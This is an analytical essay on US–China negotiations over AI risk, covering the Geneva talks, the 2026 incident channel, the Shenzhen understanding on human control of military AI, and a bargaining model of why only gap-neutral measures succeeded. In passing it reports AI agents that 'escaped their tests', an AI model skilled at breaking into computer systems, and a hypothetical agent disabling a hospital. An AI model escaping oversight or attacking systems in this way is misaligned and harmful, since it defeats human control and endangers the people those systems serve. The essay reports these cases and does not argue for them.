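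In November 2023 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in California and authorised talks on the dangers of AI. Xi seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times. But when the talks opened in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, four people who attended told the newspaper.

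Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a "trap". He was describing the motives of the other side in a negotiation, so his account needs some caution, but it fits what the delegation did. The United States had restricted chip sales to China less than two years earlier. Chinese officials would have wanted to talk about chips whether they believed that the danger was remote or that it was real and Washington was exploiting it.

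Beijing reacted similarly in September 2026, when the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about the American calls to slow down. He said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI and that all countries should promote its open development, but he did not endorse slowing down.

Commentators in the state-run Global Times, whose article Sputnik republished, were blunter. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said technology companies were using talk of a slowdown to stop competitors from narrowing the gap, and predicted that none would really slow down. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called such talk a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy for trade and economic cooperation, thought Americans feared being overtaken because they assumed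 others would treat them the way Americans would treat others.

The newspaper presented Amodei's call to slow down and Johnson's refusal as two ways of containing China. A government that reasons this way is very hard to reassure, because it expects a hostile United States to propose a slowdown as readily as one frightened of AI. But a state newspaper chooses its experts, so these views may reflect what Beijing wants people to hear more than what its leaders privately believe.

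Xi himself told Trump in September that AI "must be kept under human control", according to the Chinese government's summary of the talks, and he repeated the point in November. He gives up nothing by saying this, and it makes China look more responsible than a White House that opposes global rules. But Beijing may have become more worried since Geneva. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported alarm in both capitals over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it.

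Some writing in Chinese state media also treats the race as the problem. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion article in Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná describes American restrictions and China's drive for self-reliance as a technological security dilemma. Paraná argues for regular talks but does not call for a limit on either country's development.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

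Many specialists think Beijing cares more about using AI than about building superintelligence first. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several races instead of one, and are competing to spread AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of the economy. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials are less convinced than Americans that AGI is coming.

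China's published plans largely support this view. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for adoption, such as having AI agents and smart devices in use across more than 70% of their potential market by 2027. An earlier goal, set by the government in 2017, was about leadership, and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Spending figures support the same conclusion. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted in May that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of American salaries.

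However, low spending can mean either that China does not want to race or that it cannot. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, rejects the idea that China chose to be behind. He says that leaders of its top laboratories complain openly about having too few chips, and that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Their despair suggests that they wanted to win, but they work for companies, and the government may have other priorities.

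Sheehan says many American specialists suspect that Beijing's talk of applications hides a secret AGI programme. Nobody can rule this out, but such a programme would need large numbers of advanced chips, which it would have to take from an industry that already has too few. In April the White House science office accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the practice. This copying is not good evidence of a secret programme, because a country that wanted only to apply AI would also want the best models.

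China's response to the H200 is more revealing because it had a choice. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to Bessent, Chinese companies had ordered few of these chips while China tried to build its own, where he thinks it is "probably many years behind". A government that expected decisive superintelligence within a few years would want every chip it could get, while one that expected a long contest might worry more about depending on an American supplier. This evidence is only moderately strong, because Bessent has a political reason to play down what the sales give China, and Chinese companies may get computing power by smuggling chips or renting them abroad.

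On balance, Beijing seems to put applications and self-reliance first, while Chinese companies push towards the frontier as far as their chips allow. If so, China fears losing everything to the first superintelligence less than it fears the United States cutting off its access to technology over many years. Both are fears of subordination, but most models of the race assume the faster kind.

Where China expects AI's value to come from also affects which limits it might accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China expects AI to be worth 100, with 80 from using ordinary models in industry and 20 from frontier work. A ban on frontier training would put at most 20 at risk. A limit on chips would also threaten part of the 80, because factories and hospitals need chips to run models. Amodei proposed a slowdown together with tighter export controls, so China's anger at his plan does not show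 that it would reject a slowdown without those controls.

If China focuses on applications and only American companies are trying to build AGI, Beijing would also have a strong argument in negotiations that Washington should be the one to stop them. American officials also fear a trap in negotiations. The Los Angeles Times reports that Washington regrets both an earlier cybersecurity agreement and the terms on which China entered the World Trade Organization, and that Beijing has a record of using its position as the weaker party to win concessions.

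### What they have agreed

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Source of the agreement's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Peru, November 2024 | To keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons | Accord between Biden and Xi |
| Washington, September 2026 | To hold a dialogue on AI and create a channel for reporting incidents | Announcements by both governments |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | To keep humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent's spoken account |

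Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to build on the Peru accord, but says it did not seem interested. That changed because of Mythos, and in May 2026, before Trump visited Beijing, officials from both countries quietly discussed an emergency channel. A senior American official said the White House wanted something like the channels it already had with China in other fields, but had not decided how formal it should be.

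#### The September dialogue and incident channel

Trump and Xi approved the channel in Washington in September. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would cover risks and benefits and meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would trigger the channel or what a warning would contain.

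Experts who spoke to VOA suggested some answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that broke into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command.

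Suppose such a channel exists and an AI agent from the United States disables a Chinese hospital. Beijing initially sees a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate. It thinks Washington would report an accident 90% of the time, and would falsely report a deliberate attack as an accident 30% of the time. If a report arrives, Beijing's estimate that the attack was deliberate falls to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.45), or 25%. If no report arrives, it rises to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.05), or about 88%.

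Beijing could therefore wrongly take silence as a sign of guilt if the American government said nothing because the company responsible had not told it about the accident. Triolo points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The channel would also be useless if Beijing thought Washington would call every attack an accident, because a report would then leave Beijing's estimate at 50%.

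In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments next to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. The new chip rules came six days later.

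#### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this. On the same day, however, the two leaders and Vladimir Putin issued a written joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

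The Chinese account is more cautious than Bessent's. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the account mentions no specific limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

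The difference between approving a strike and approving an operation matters because speed is one of the main reasons militaries want AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide and act faster than their enemies. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will rely on the machine's recommendation. The United States announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. A rule requiring human approval of each strike would slow both militaries down, but a looser rule would let a commander approve an entire operation in advance.

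Trump also said in November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted moderate regulation. In Shenzhen that same week, he had promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he means light rules that each country writes for itself, but he has not said what the guardrails are.

Contacts between the two militaries have grown at the same time. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. The two sides have been slow to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagree about it. Trump expects Xi to attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). That would be the two leaders'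 fourth meeting of the year.

### Why these measures were possible

None of these agreements limits how fast either country may develop AI, and none gives China chips, so they leave the gap between the two countries as it was. That may be why the two governments were able to agree.

Suppose a measure reduces the shared danger, which is worth 10 to each power, and each month of the gap is worth 4. If the measure closes the gap by three months, the leading power gains 10 but loses 12, so it refuses. If it widens the gap by three months, the trailing power refuses for the same reason. Both accept only if the gap changes by less than two and a half months. They can therefore agree on an incident channel that doesn't change the gap, even if it reduces the danger only slightly. This fits Chris McGuire's view that September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on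 while China believes it can catch up.

An incident channel would also have left the gap between the two powers unchanged in 2024, and Xi had seemed to favour one, but the Geneva talks went nowhere. Something else must have changed by 2026. The most obvious candidate is the danger, since Mythos and the agents that escaped their tests gave both governments real incidents to worry about. That would explain why the Trump administration showed little interest in talks in early 2025 but sought them in May 2026.

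Ordinary diplomacy may also have helped. The September summit extended a tariff truce and included a Chinese promise to buy American coal, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). Two leaders who wanted a successful summit could add an AI dialogue without giving up much. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a meeting that produced no major breakthroughs and was useful mostly for its working groups, which might stop disputes from escalating.

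The agreements also required little of either country. No company has to change its products because of them, and either government could abandon them immediately. If concern about the gap were the only obstacle, the two governments should also have agreed on measures that burdened both countries without changing the gap. For example, both could require a month of safety tests before every major release, which would delay their developers equally. Trump objects to such rules partly because of what they would cost American business, and he would have that objection even without competition from China.

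Washington does not always protect its lead, as the H200 chip sales to China show. The administration seems willing to give up some of that lead for money, which makes it harder to argue that fear of subordination prevents it from giving up any for safety.

Even the incident channel might not stay neutral, because the power with the more advanced systems would have more to reveal. A useful report on an escaped agent would describe what the agent could do and how it got out. Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides can protect such information.

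It therefore seems likely that only measures with little effect on the gap had a chance, but that this alone was not enough to bring them about. They probably happened because both governments were alarmed and had to give up little. Compulsory reporting of AI accidents in both countries would be a good test, because it would leave the gap almost unchanged but force each government to impose a burden on its own companies. Agreeing to it would show that both governments fear losing control enough to accept that burden, while the gap could hardly explain a refusal.
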